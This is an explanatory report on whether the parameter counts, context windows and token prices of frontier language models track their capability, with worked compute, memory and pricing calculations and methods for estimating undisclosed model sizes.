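# Model size, context length and token price in frontier language models, and whether they move with capability

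## What parameters, context windows and token prices measure

A large language model is a computer program that reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and writes it one token at a time. People have long described the leading models by how many parameters (learned numbers) they store, how many tokens they accept at once, and how much their makers charge per token. Buyers and commentators have often treated all three figures as rough signs of how capable a model is.

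Judging models by parameter count once made sense. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and GPT-4 had a reported 1.8 trillion in March 2023, though OpenAI never published a number. If that report is right, the count grew about 15,000-fold in five years. Then the leading models apparently shrank. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. He inferred these figures from prices and serving speeds and warned that the one for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, so the decline is more certain than the exact sizes. He also expected the next generation of models to be larger again.

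Scores on Epoch AI's capability index kept rising anyway, from 126 for GPT-4 to 129 for GPT-4o, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The uncertainty ranges of GPT-4 and GPT-4o overlap so much that GPT-4o may not have improved on GPT-4 at all. But even equal scores would be surprising if GPT-4o had perhaps an eighth of GPT-4's parameters.

### Parameters

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and the finished model stores. Their total number determines how much memory the model needs. The amount of arithmetic the model does per token depends on its active parameters, which are the weights it uses for any one token. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot,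 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to posts by Epoch AI in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Which of two models is larger can depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model released in December 2024, uses all 70 billion of its parameters on each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in April 2025, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active, as its name indicates. The Qwen model therefore has more than three times as many parameters to store in memory as the Llama model, but uses less than a third as many on each token.

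The link from parameters to computing cost is simple enough to do on paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual approximation. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so producing one token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. That pass costs about twice as much as the forward one because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in deriving the same rule for a coding model, it needs gradients (directions of adjustment) for both the weights and their inputs. The sum is about 6N operations per training token, and for a run on D tokens

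C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

N has to count only the parameters active on each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, already had a column for the active fraction in its compute table. It included this because Google's T5 model has separate halves for reading and writing, and uses only half its weights on any one token.

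Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating each token afterwards takes about 200 billion. If the company halves the parameters and doubles the training tokens, training takes the same number of operations, but generating each token takes half as many. Training compute can therefore stay the same, or grow, while models get smaller.

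The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. That was a fair simplification for the models in the GPT-3 paper, where attention typically took less than 10% of the compute. The rule also leaves out the computation used to produce the training text, which matters more now that companies generate some of that text with other models. Researchers keep using the rule partly because leaving out details makes training runs easier to compare. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to every run because operation counts would otherwise vary with each team's software.

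Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, fell smoothly as parameters, data or compute grew, provided the other two were not in short supply. Doubling the parameters alone cut the loss by about 5%. A model eight times as large needed roughly five times the data to keep a lack of data from worsening its loss. Parameters are therefore one of several inputs to capability, and a model's capability cannot be inferred from its parameter count alone. For example, LLaMA-7B and Mistral 7B both have about 7 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's data, LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in February 2023, scores 96, while Mistral 7B, which a French company released that September, scores 112. Their uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

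### The context window

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model accepts in one request, as stated by its developer. Input and output usually share this limit. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's September 2026 flagship, made up of at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained in 2020 had a context window of 1,024 tokens.

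Longer contexts use more memory. When a model writes a token, attention compares it with every earlier token, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, at every layer of the network. The system stores these lists in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token, so the cache grows with every token in the context.

By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, N = 12 × layers × width², a plain dense model with 100 layers and a width of 12,000 has about 173 billion parameters, close to GPT-3. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. The model's cache holds 2 × 100 × 12,000 numbers per token, or 2.4 million, so a million-token context requires 2.4 trillion, about fourteen times the number of parameters. Attention also adds roughly 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token, which is under 1% of the 2N figure at 1,024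 tokens and equal to it at 144,000. Newer designs store much less per token and make fewer comparisons, which is one reason million-token windows exist.

A company can widen a model's context window without adding parameters, though it usually has to train the model further on long texts first. It then decides how long a request it will serve, and on what terms. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by half once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, and the higher rates apply to the whole request. Input for a 270,000-token prompt therefore costs $2.70, while input for a 300,000-token prompt costs $6.00. In this sense the window is a product feature. Its length doesn't measure how accurately the model works with that much text, which can only be determined by testing.

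### The price of a token

Makers publish list prices per million tokens, with different rates for input, cached input and output. Input tokens are what the user sends. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and stored, so that it can skip most of the work of reading it again. Output tokens are what the model writes. Many recent models also write reasoning tokens to work towards an answer before giving it, and makers usually bill these as output even when the user never sees them. OpenAI describes the bill as the number of tokens in each category times that category's rate, added up.

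Suppose someone sends GPT-6.2 Astra a 10,000-token report and, a few minutes later, asks a follow-up question with a 2,000-token memo attached. The model then writes 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. The standard rates come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, as of 21 November 2026.

| Item | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Report (cached input) | 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.004 |
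| Question and memo (input) | 2,000 | $8.00 | $0.016 |
| Reasoning tokens (output rate) | 3,000 | $40.00 | $0.120 |
| Answer (output) | 500 | $40.00 | $0.020 |
| Total | 15,500 | | $0.160 |

Reasoning makes up three quarters of the bill. The report is by far the longest item but accounts for only 2.5% of the cost, although storing it initially cost a separate $0.10 at the 30-minute cache rate. Without reasoning, the whole request would have cost $0.04. The cost here depends most on how many tokens the model writes, which a quoted price per token does not include.

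Token prices also are not proportional to computation. By the 2N rule, an input token and an output token take about the same number of operations, yet output costs five times as much. Part of the gap arises because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently.

Other price differences are harder to explain by engineering. OpenAI sells the same GPT-6.2 Astra at half the standard rate to customers who can wait for a batch to finish, at double in a fast mode, and at triple in an "Ultrafast" mode, whose rate rises to six times standard on 1 March 2027. The request in the table costs 8 cents at the batch rate and will cost 96 cents at the new Ultrafast rate. Faster service uses more hardware per customer, so part of the price difference reflects cost. But a doubling scheduled for a set date looks more like the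 end of an introductory offer.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with input and output rates 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. The cached rate fell by 60%, and the request in the table became 22% cheaper. These percentages don't show whether the new model is smaller, runs on better chips or is sold at a thinner margin, because a list price is a commercial decision that depends on more than the cost of serving the model. For the same reason, Erdil had to assume a markup for each company when he inferred model sizes from prices.

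### The frontier and the capability index

For tracing a trend, it is most useful to define a frontier model as one that led on measured capability when it came out. Companies use the term more loosely, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model". Epoch AI draws its trend lines through models that meet the stricter definition, with separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, misses the list because it scored 161 against Claude Fable 5's 162. That difference is well inside the uncertainty of both scores, so an account of the leading models should also include close runners-up.

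These scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that Epoch AI estimates for each model from results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

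The ECI uses benchmark results alone, which makes it useful for comparisons with size and price. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation assumes nothing about how capability relates to compute or release date, so the formula cannot have created a link with either. However, companies can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI accepts that some scores are too high as a result. The scores quoted here come from data of 1 September 2026, before the change of statistical method that Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

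### Two meanings of moving together

Someone who claims that context windows and capability "move together" may mean that both rose over the same years. That is easy to check but shows very little about causes, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. For example, the ECI of frontier models rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, in nearly a straight line, so it would correlate almost perfectly with the number of days since any given date.

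The claim may also mean that, among models of the same date, those that are higher on one measure tend to be higher on the other. A researcher can apply this stricter test by comparing models released at about the same time, or by subtracting the upward trend from both series and checking whether the remainders are still correlated.

Size can move with capability among models released together but not across generations. Meta released Llama 2 in several sizes on 18 July 2023. In Epoch AI's data, the versions with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters score 98, 106, 105 and 114, so the larger models mostly did better. Nine months later, Meta's Llama 3-8B scored 116 with about a ninth of the parameters of the largest Llama 2. The ranges for those two scores overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that the small model roughly matched the large one.

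Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks, meaning that models that rank high on one tend to rank high on the others. If the models compared come from different years, some of that correlation may only reflect that newer models beat older ones at nearly everything.

Even a correlation at a fixed date does not establish a cause. A company with a larger budget can afford both more parameters and more training data, so if its model does better, the data may be the reason.

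## Published model sizes and context windows

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model OpenAI launched without giving a parameter count, according to The Decoder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold the counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most sizes on record since GPT-4's release come from companies that release open weights, which anyone can download and count. The other main source is Elon Musk, who often mentions in public how large his company xAI's Grok models are.

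Context windows are much easier to trace than model sizes. Customers need to know how long a request they can send, so makers advertise the limit even when they keep the model's size secret.

### Parameter counts since 2018

In the table below, "documented" means the maker published the count, "stated" means Musk gave it in public, and "reported" means the figure has neither source. A dash means the maker has given no active count.

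| Model | Maker | Release | Total | Active | Basis |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | Documented |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Documented |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Documented |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | – | Reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | Documented |
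| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Documented |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3 trillion | – | Stated |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 3 trillion | – | Stated |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | Documented |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Documented |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | February 2026 | 0.5 trillion | – | Stated |
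| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Documented |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | – | Stated |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Documented |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | Documented |
| Grok 4.8 | xAI | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 | 2.5 trillion | – | Stated |
| Grok 5 | xAI | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 | 6 trillion | – | Stated |

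GPT-4's parameter count is the least certain of those for released models. Erdil used 1.8 trillion, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* put the usual estimate at around 1 trillion. Any growth rate that starts or ends at GPT-4 depends on which estimate is used.

The reported sizes of xAI's Grok models fell before rising again. In November 2025 Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 would launch in early 2026 with 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI instead released smaller models. Musk put Grok 4.20 at about half a trillion parameters. Moon (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 9 July in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Its base model has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. That is half the size of Grok 4, yet Musk presented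 Grok 4.5 as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Opus.

Sizes then rose again. Musk gave 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 4.7 and 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* expected Grok 4.7 around 12 September 2026, but it had slipped by some days when IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported the Grok 4.8 figure on 14 September. The likely cause of the delay, according to IT之家, was an overly harsh training penalty on long answers, which made the model stop too early on hard tasks. It is not clear that more parameters would have fixed this.

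IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reported that Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8, still unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and that Grok 5 should overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months. Geeky Gadgets' *Inside the Grok 5 Roadmap* reported that xAI plans a 10-trillion-parameter version of Grok 5. That size is only planned, and a year of delay has made it less certain, so it does not belong in a trend of released models.

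Musk's numbers for released models are more useful, though he gives only one figure per model, with no breakdown. Stanford HAI describes a 32-billion-parameter model as nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 has a little under 3 trillion parameters. This matches Musk's figure, but may well have come from him.

### How fast sizes grew

A yearly growth rate depends heavily on which two models are compared. Each rate below is the constant yearly multiplier that would take the earlier model's count to the later model's over the time between their releases. A rate of 1 means no change, and a rate below 1 means the count fell.

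| From | To | Total, per year | Active, per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | ×42 | ×42 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | ×2.3 | unknown |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | ×1.2 | ×1.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | ×1.14 | unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | ×2.6 | ×0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | ×2.5 | ×1.9 |
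| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | ×0.6 | unknown |

Chip analyst Linley Gwennap told a conference in April 2021 that language models were growing around 40-fold a year, as IET's *Smaller chips bigger packages even bigger headaches* reported. That pace had nearly ended by then. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the total parameter count grew 2.3-fold a year if GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, and 1.9-fold if it had 1 trillion.

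The largest total parameter counts grew slowly after GPT-4. If they had kept growing from 1.8 trillion at the rate seen between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest models of July 2026 would have had about 30 trillion parameters. The largest released model in the table has 3 trillion. Growth from GPT-4 to Kimi K3 was 14% a year, or 36% using the lower figure for GPT-4, and both rates are far below the earlier one.

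Open-weight models started well behind, so their total parameter counts more than doubled each year while the record across all models changed little. Llama 3.1 405B had less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported size, and Kimi K3 has about one and a half times GPT-4's reported size. The apparent trend depends on which models are included, since xAI's releases up to July 2026 got smaller.

Active parameter counts followed yet another path. In dense models, active and total counts are equal, and the largest dense models came early. Stanford HAI's charts include Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) and Google's PaLM (540 billion), both of which predate GPT-4. Makers of open models then switched to mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but uses less than a tenth as many on each token.

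Moonshot AI's official model description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the model contains 896 specialised sub-networks and sends each token through only 16 of them. By the 2N rule, Kimi K3, one of the largest models of 2026, needs about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B and 350 billion for GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, which has one-sixteenth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

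But the active count has started to rise again. Moonshot's previous generation, Kimi K2, had 1.04 trillion parameters and used 32 billion at a time, according to AgentWiki's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2*. With K3, Moonshot multiplied the total by 2.7 and the active count by 3.25 in about a year. K3 is an exception so far, since the other mixture-of-experts models in the table with known active counts use between 32 and 49 billion.

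Even the total parameter count is only a loose guide to how much memory a model needs. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter. Moonshot releases K3 in a compressed format of about four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, according to SemiAnalysis. At that size, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 1,400 GB, which is less than twice as much memory as Llama for about seven times the parameters.

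### Omdia's figure of 5% a year

In spring 2026, the market research firm Omdia estimated that parameter counts of frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported this estimate on 27 April, as did Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, and BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) published nearly the same text a month later. All three repeat one announcement, so they count as one piece of evidence.

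In that announcement, Omdia names no models and does not say how it defines the frontier, whether it counts total or active parameters, or how it treats undisclosed sizes. The claim can still be tested with different starting points. Growth of 5% a year compounds to about 28% over five years. If the starting point is GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the frontier in spring 2026 should have been around 220 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro had seven times that many, so the claim cannot be right if it starts from GPT-3.

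A much larger starting point fits Omdia's figure better. In early 2021 Google published Switch, a research model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which IET says overtook GPT-3. Growth of 5% a year from Switch would give about 2 trillion parameters in spring 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 1.6 trillion, which would mean no growth, while Grok 4's 3 trillion would mean about 13% a year. Omdia's figure falls between the two. Kimi K3, which came out after the announcement, would mean about 11% a year from Switch.

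A rate of 5% is believable for the largest total parameter counts if Omdia began with a model like Switch. Switch was a sparse research model, not the most capable system of its day, so the rate would then describe the largest models rather than the best ones. It also doesn't cover active parameters, which fell by about half each year between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3.

The underlying data are not precise enough to support a figure of 5%. Many analysts use Epoch AI's database of models, which gives each entry a confidence label. According to Our World in Data, even the best label, "confident", allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction. The label applies to the least certain of three recorded values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so a parameter count may be more accurate than its label indicates. But for estimated sizes, a total change of 28% over five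 years is far too small to detect.

Missing models are a bigger problem. Stanford HAI, using the February 2026 version of the same database, found that reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years. It warned that this probably understates real growth, because the companies with the most computing power had stopped reporting. The published record is good evidence that the 40-fold yearly growth ended, but whether the largest undisclosed models grew by 5% or 50% a year has to be estimated from price and speed.

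### Advertised context windows

Context windows grew fastest as parameter counts were levelling off. The next table lists the maximum window each maker advertised, with most figures rounded.

| Model | Maker | Release | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 8,000 and 32,000 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 100,000 |
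| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | November 2023 | 200,000 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 2 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 1 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 10 million |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 200,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 1 million |
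| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1.05 million |

From GPT-3 to the larger version of GPT-4, the context window grew about 2.7-fold a year. Over the next fourteen months, the largest window rose from 32,000 tokens to 2 million, or about thirty-fold a year.

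Epoch AI arrived at the same rate by a different method. It took the advertised windows of 123 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and kept those that were among the ten longest on the day of their release. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the window against the release date:

log₁₀(window) = a + b × (date in years)

A slope b of about 1.5 means context windows grow by a factor of 10^1.5, or roughly 30, each year. The line accounts for 76% of the variation in the logarithm of window length. Epoch AI repeated the fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the data and got a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold growth a year.

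Under the "ten longest" rule, the first ten models in any dataset qualify automatically, because there are not yet ten longer ones. Here they include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-70B, which accepted only 4,000 tokens each when Claude 2 already accepted 100,000. These short early windows lower the left end of the line and make it steeper.

The growth rate of the longest context window depends heavily on one model, Llama 4 Scout. Among the models in Epoch AI's data, the longest window rose from 32,000 tokens in June 2023 to Scout's 10 million in April 2025, or about 24-fold a year. Without Scout, the record in June 2025 was still the 2 million tokens that Google had reached in May 2024, and the rate over the two years falls to about 8-fold a year, below the lower bound of the published interval.

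### A ceiling near one million

The data behind the thirty-fold trend end on 5 June 2025, and context windows have fallen short of the trend since. OpenAI offered about 1 million tokens with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and GPT-6 Astra accepts 1.05 million. At thirty-fold growth a year, OpenAI's next flagships would have reached more than 100 million by September 2026, and even the low end of the trend's interval implies about 25 million.

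Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had a 2-million-token window in February 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro launched a month later with 1 million, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same in early 2026. Scout's advertised window is still far longer than that of any other model in the table, including those from 2026. However, *The million token models* (aicentral) cites independent tests in which Scout's recall got worse beyond a million tokens.

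More companies have offered long context windows since mid-2024. When Google reached 2 million tokens in May 2024, its window was ten times as long as Anthropic's and about sixteen times as long as OpenAI's. Anthropic kept a 200,000-token window from Claude 2.1 to Claude Opus 4. By spring 2026, aicentral listed million-token models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) reports that, of the eight flagships launched between 12 and 30 April 2026, those from DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba accepted a million tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, another of the eight, still had a 256,000-token window, according to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*. Moonshot reached a million tokens with K3 three months later.

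aicentral describes this as a race that ended when five frontier models reached a million tokens within a single quarter of 2026. The dates do not quite fit. One of the five, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, appears in Epoch AI's data with a release date of April 2025, and Google had passed a million in 2024. It took about two years for the other leading companies to catch up with Google, and in that time Google halved its own maximum.

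The longest windows at the leading companies therefore stopped growing while capability kept rising. Frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index continued to climb while the typical maximum fell from 2 million tokens back to 1 million. Because other makers were catching up, the average window across all makers kept growing until 2026, so an analyst who used the average would still find windows rising along with capability.

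Context window length also has little to do with model size. In October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, which has 8 billion parameters according to its name, had a million-token window, while Llama 3.1 405B had a window of 128,000 tokens. S&P Global (2026) reported that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has a million-token window and 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Kimi K3 has the same window length and 23 times as many total parameters.

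### The memory a long context takes

The key-value cache is one reason a million tokens used to be difficult. Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta published its full design. The model has 126 layers. At each layer it stores keys and values for 8 heads, which are parallel units that each make their own comparison between tokens, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, every token in the context takes

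2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

or about half a megabyte. The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes.

At the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes about 66 GB. At a million tokens it would take 516 GB, compared with 810 GB for the weights. An Nvidia H200, a common chip for running such models, has 141 GB of memory, so the weights would need six chips and the cache for one million-token request nearly four more. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each user needs a separate cache. The caches for two requests of a million tokens each would take more memory than the weights.

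Generation also slows, because at a million tokens of context the system would have to read all 516 GB of cache, plus the weights, for each new token.

Llama 3.1 405B already saves memory by using grouped-query attention. Its 128 attention heads, which retrieve information from the context, are divided into groups of 16, and each group shares one set of keys and values. If every head had its own set, the cache would be sixteen times as large, and a million tokens would need more than 8,000 GB.

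Later designs save much more memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), in which each layer stores one short compressed list per token, from which it computes the keys and values for all heads. That list has 576 numbers, compared with 2,048 per layer in Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek-V3 also has fewer layers, at 61. Its cache takes about 70 KB per token, or 70 GB for a million tokens, roughly a seventh of Llama's.

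Kimi K3 goes further by using ordinary attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use a form of linear attention that Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it with each new token, so it needs no more memory after a million tokens than after a thousand. The 24 ordinary layers use a version of MLA and keep an entry for every token. SemiAnalysis lists these as every fourth layer and the last one.

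Only about a quarter of K3's layers therefore have a cache that grows with the context. If each of these layers stored as much per token as a layer of DeepSeek-V3, the cache for a million tokens would take about 28 GB plus the fixed blocks, around a twentieth of what Llama 3.1 405B would need. K3's exact figure depends on the length of its compressed lists, but having fewer layers with growing caches reduces memory use whatever that length is.

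Linear attention blurs or overwrites some earlier details because its fixed-size block cannot hold everything in an ever longer text. The 24 full layers let the model look up exact earlier tokens, which is presumably why Moonshot kept them. Operators can also store the cache in fewer bits per number, or move parts of it from the chip to cheaper memory and fast storage, which Omdia describes as increasingly important for AI agents that work through long histories of tool use. With caches this small, memory for a single request no longer explains why flagship windows stop near a million tokens.

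## Estimates of the sizes that companies do not publish

Outsiders can estimate a model's undisclosed size in two main ways. They can work out how large the model could be and still run at the speed and price offered, or they can test how many obscure facts it has memorised. Either method gives the size to within a factor of two or three at best, and for some models the error is much larger.

### Estimating size from speed and price

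A model writes one token at a time, and at every step the chips must read the active weights from memory. This reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic when few people are using the system, so the memory's bandwidth (how much data it delivers per second) limits the speed:

steps per second ≤ (chips × bandwidth per chip) ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

A dense model with 400 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 0.4 terabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, each reading 4.8 terabytes per second, can together read all the weights at most 96 times a second. Each pass through the weights produces one token per user, so no user receives more than about 96 tokens a second. Real systems are slower because the chips also have to read the key-value cache and exchange results with each other.

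An outsider can reverse this calculation to get an upper limit on size. Outsiders don't know how many chips the company uses, though, and using sixteen instead of eight would double the limit. The token price helps them estimate the number, because extra chips cost money. Erdil values an H200 at $3 an hour, so eight cost $24 an hour. If they served one user at the maximum speed, they would generate about 346,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $69 per million.

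Companies reduce this cost by serving many users at once, which is called batching. The chips read the weights once per step and use them for every user in the batch. With 64 users and no loss of speed, the cost would fall to about $1.09 per million tokens. In practice, each extra user adds cache to read and arithmetic to do, so larger batches are slower. A company can therefore run the same model fast at a high cost per token or slowly at a low one. Erdil modelled this trade-off for GPT-4 and for hypothetical smaller versions of it, then looked for the version that best matched what OpenAI was selling.

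In December 2024 OpenAI served the newest version of GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil inferred from his model that OpenAI could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second only if GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4, probably about an eighth of its size. He therefore estimated that GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, with a stated factor-of-two error that gives a range of roughly 100 to 400 billion.

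Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less well supported. Anthropic served Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million tokens. Erdil thought a very well optimised system might serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. He estimated a smaller size for Sonnet because he assumed that Anthropic charges well above its costs, and because Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context. If Anthropic's markup was small, Sonnet could have been several times larger than he estimated.

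Quantisation, storing each weight in fewer bits, is another source of error. At half a byte per weight, a model with 800 billion parameters takes no longer to read from memory than one with 400 billion at a full byte. Software can also produce more than one token per step by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. The estimate will be too low if the company has a thinner profit margin, uses fewer bits per weight or runs better software than the analyst assumes.

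Mixture-of-experts models complicate the calculation further. When the chips serve one user, they read only the active weights. But the tokens of a large batch go to many different sub-networks, so the chips may have to read most of the model at every step. Speed therefore depends on both the active and the total parameter counts. Erdil's hypothetical models were scaled-down copies of GPT-4, so his estimate assumes that GPT-4o has similar proportions. If GPT-4o uses a smaller share of its weights on each token, it could have more parameters in total than he estimated.

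Open-weight models offer some support that doesn't depend on any company's markup. Erdil pointed out that Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined benchmark index. This shows that a much smaller model could match GPT-4 by late 2024, though not that OpenAI had built one. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks in April 2023. It repeats Erdil's two figures without his error margin and adds no independent evidence for them.

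### Estimating size from obscure facts

In April 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) took a different approach and estimated how many parameters a model has from the number of obscure facts it can recall. Li is chief scientist at Pine AI, a start-up that makes an AI assistant.

The idea is that a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem from general rules, but has to store a fact such as the year a small museum opened. If the year could be any between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments that Li cites found that language models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a billion such dates would therefore take at least 2.5 billion parameters.

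This limit alone isn't enough to estimate the size of a large model, because all the answers in Li's test would fit in a few thousand parameters if a model stored nothing else. The questions are useful as a sample of facts. Some facts appear on thousands of web pages and others on only a few, and larger models tend to store more of the rare ones. The share of questions that a model answers correctly therefore indicates how much rare material it has stored.

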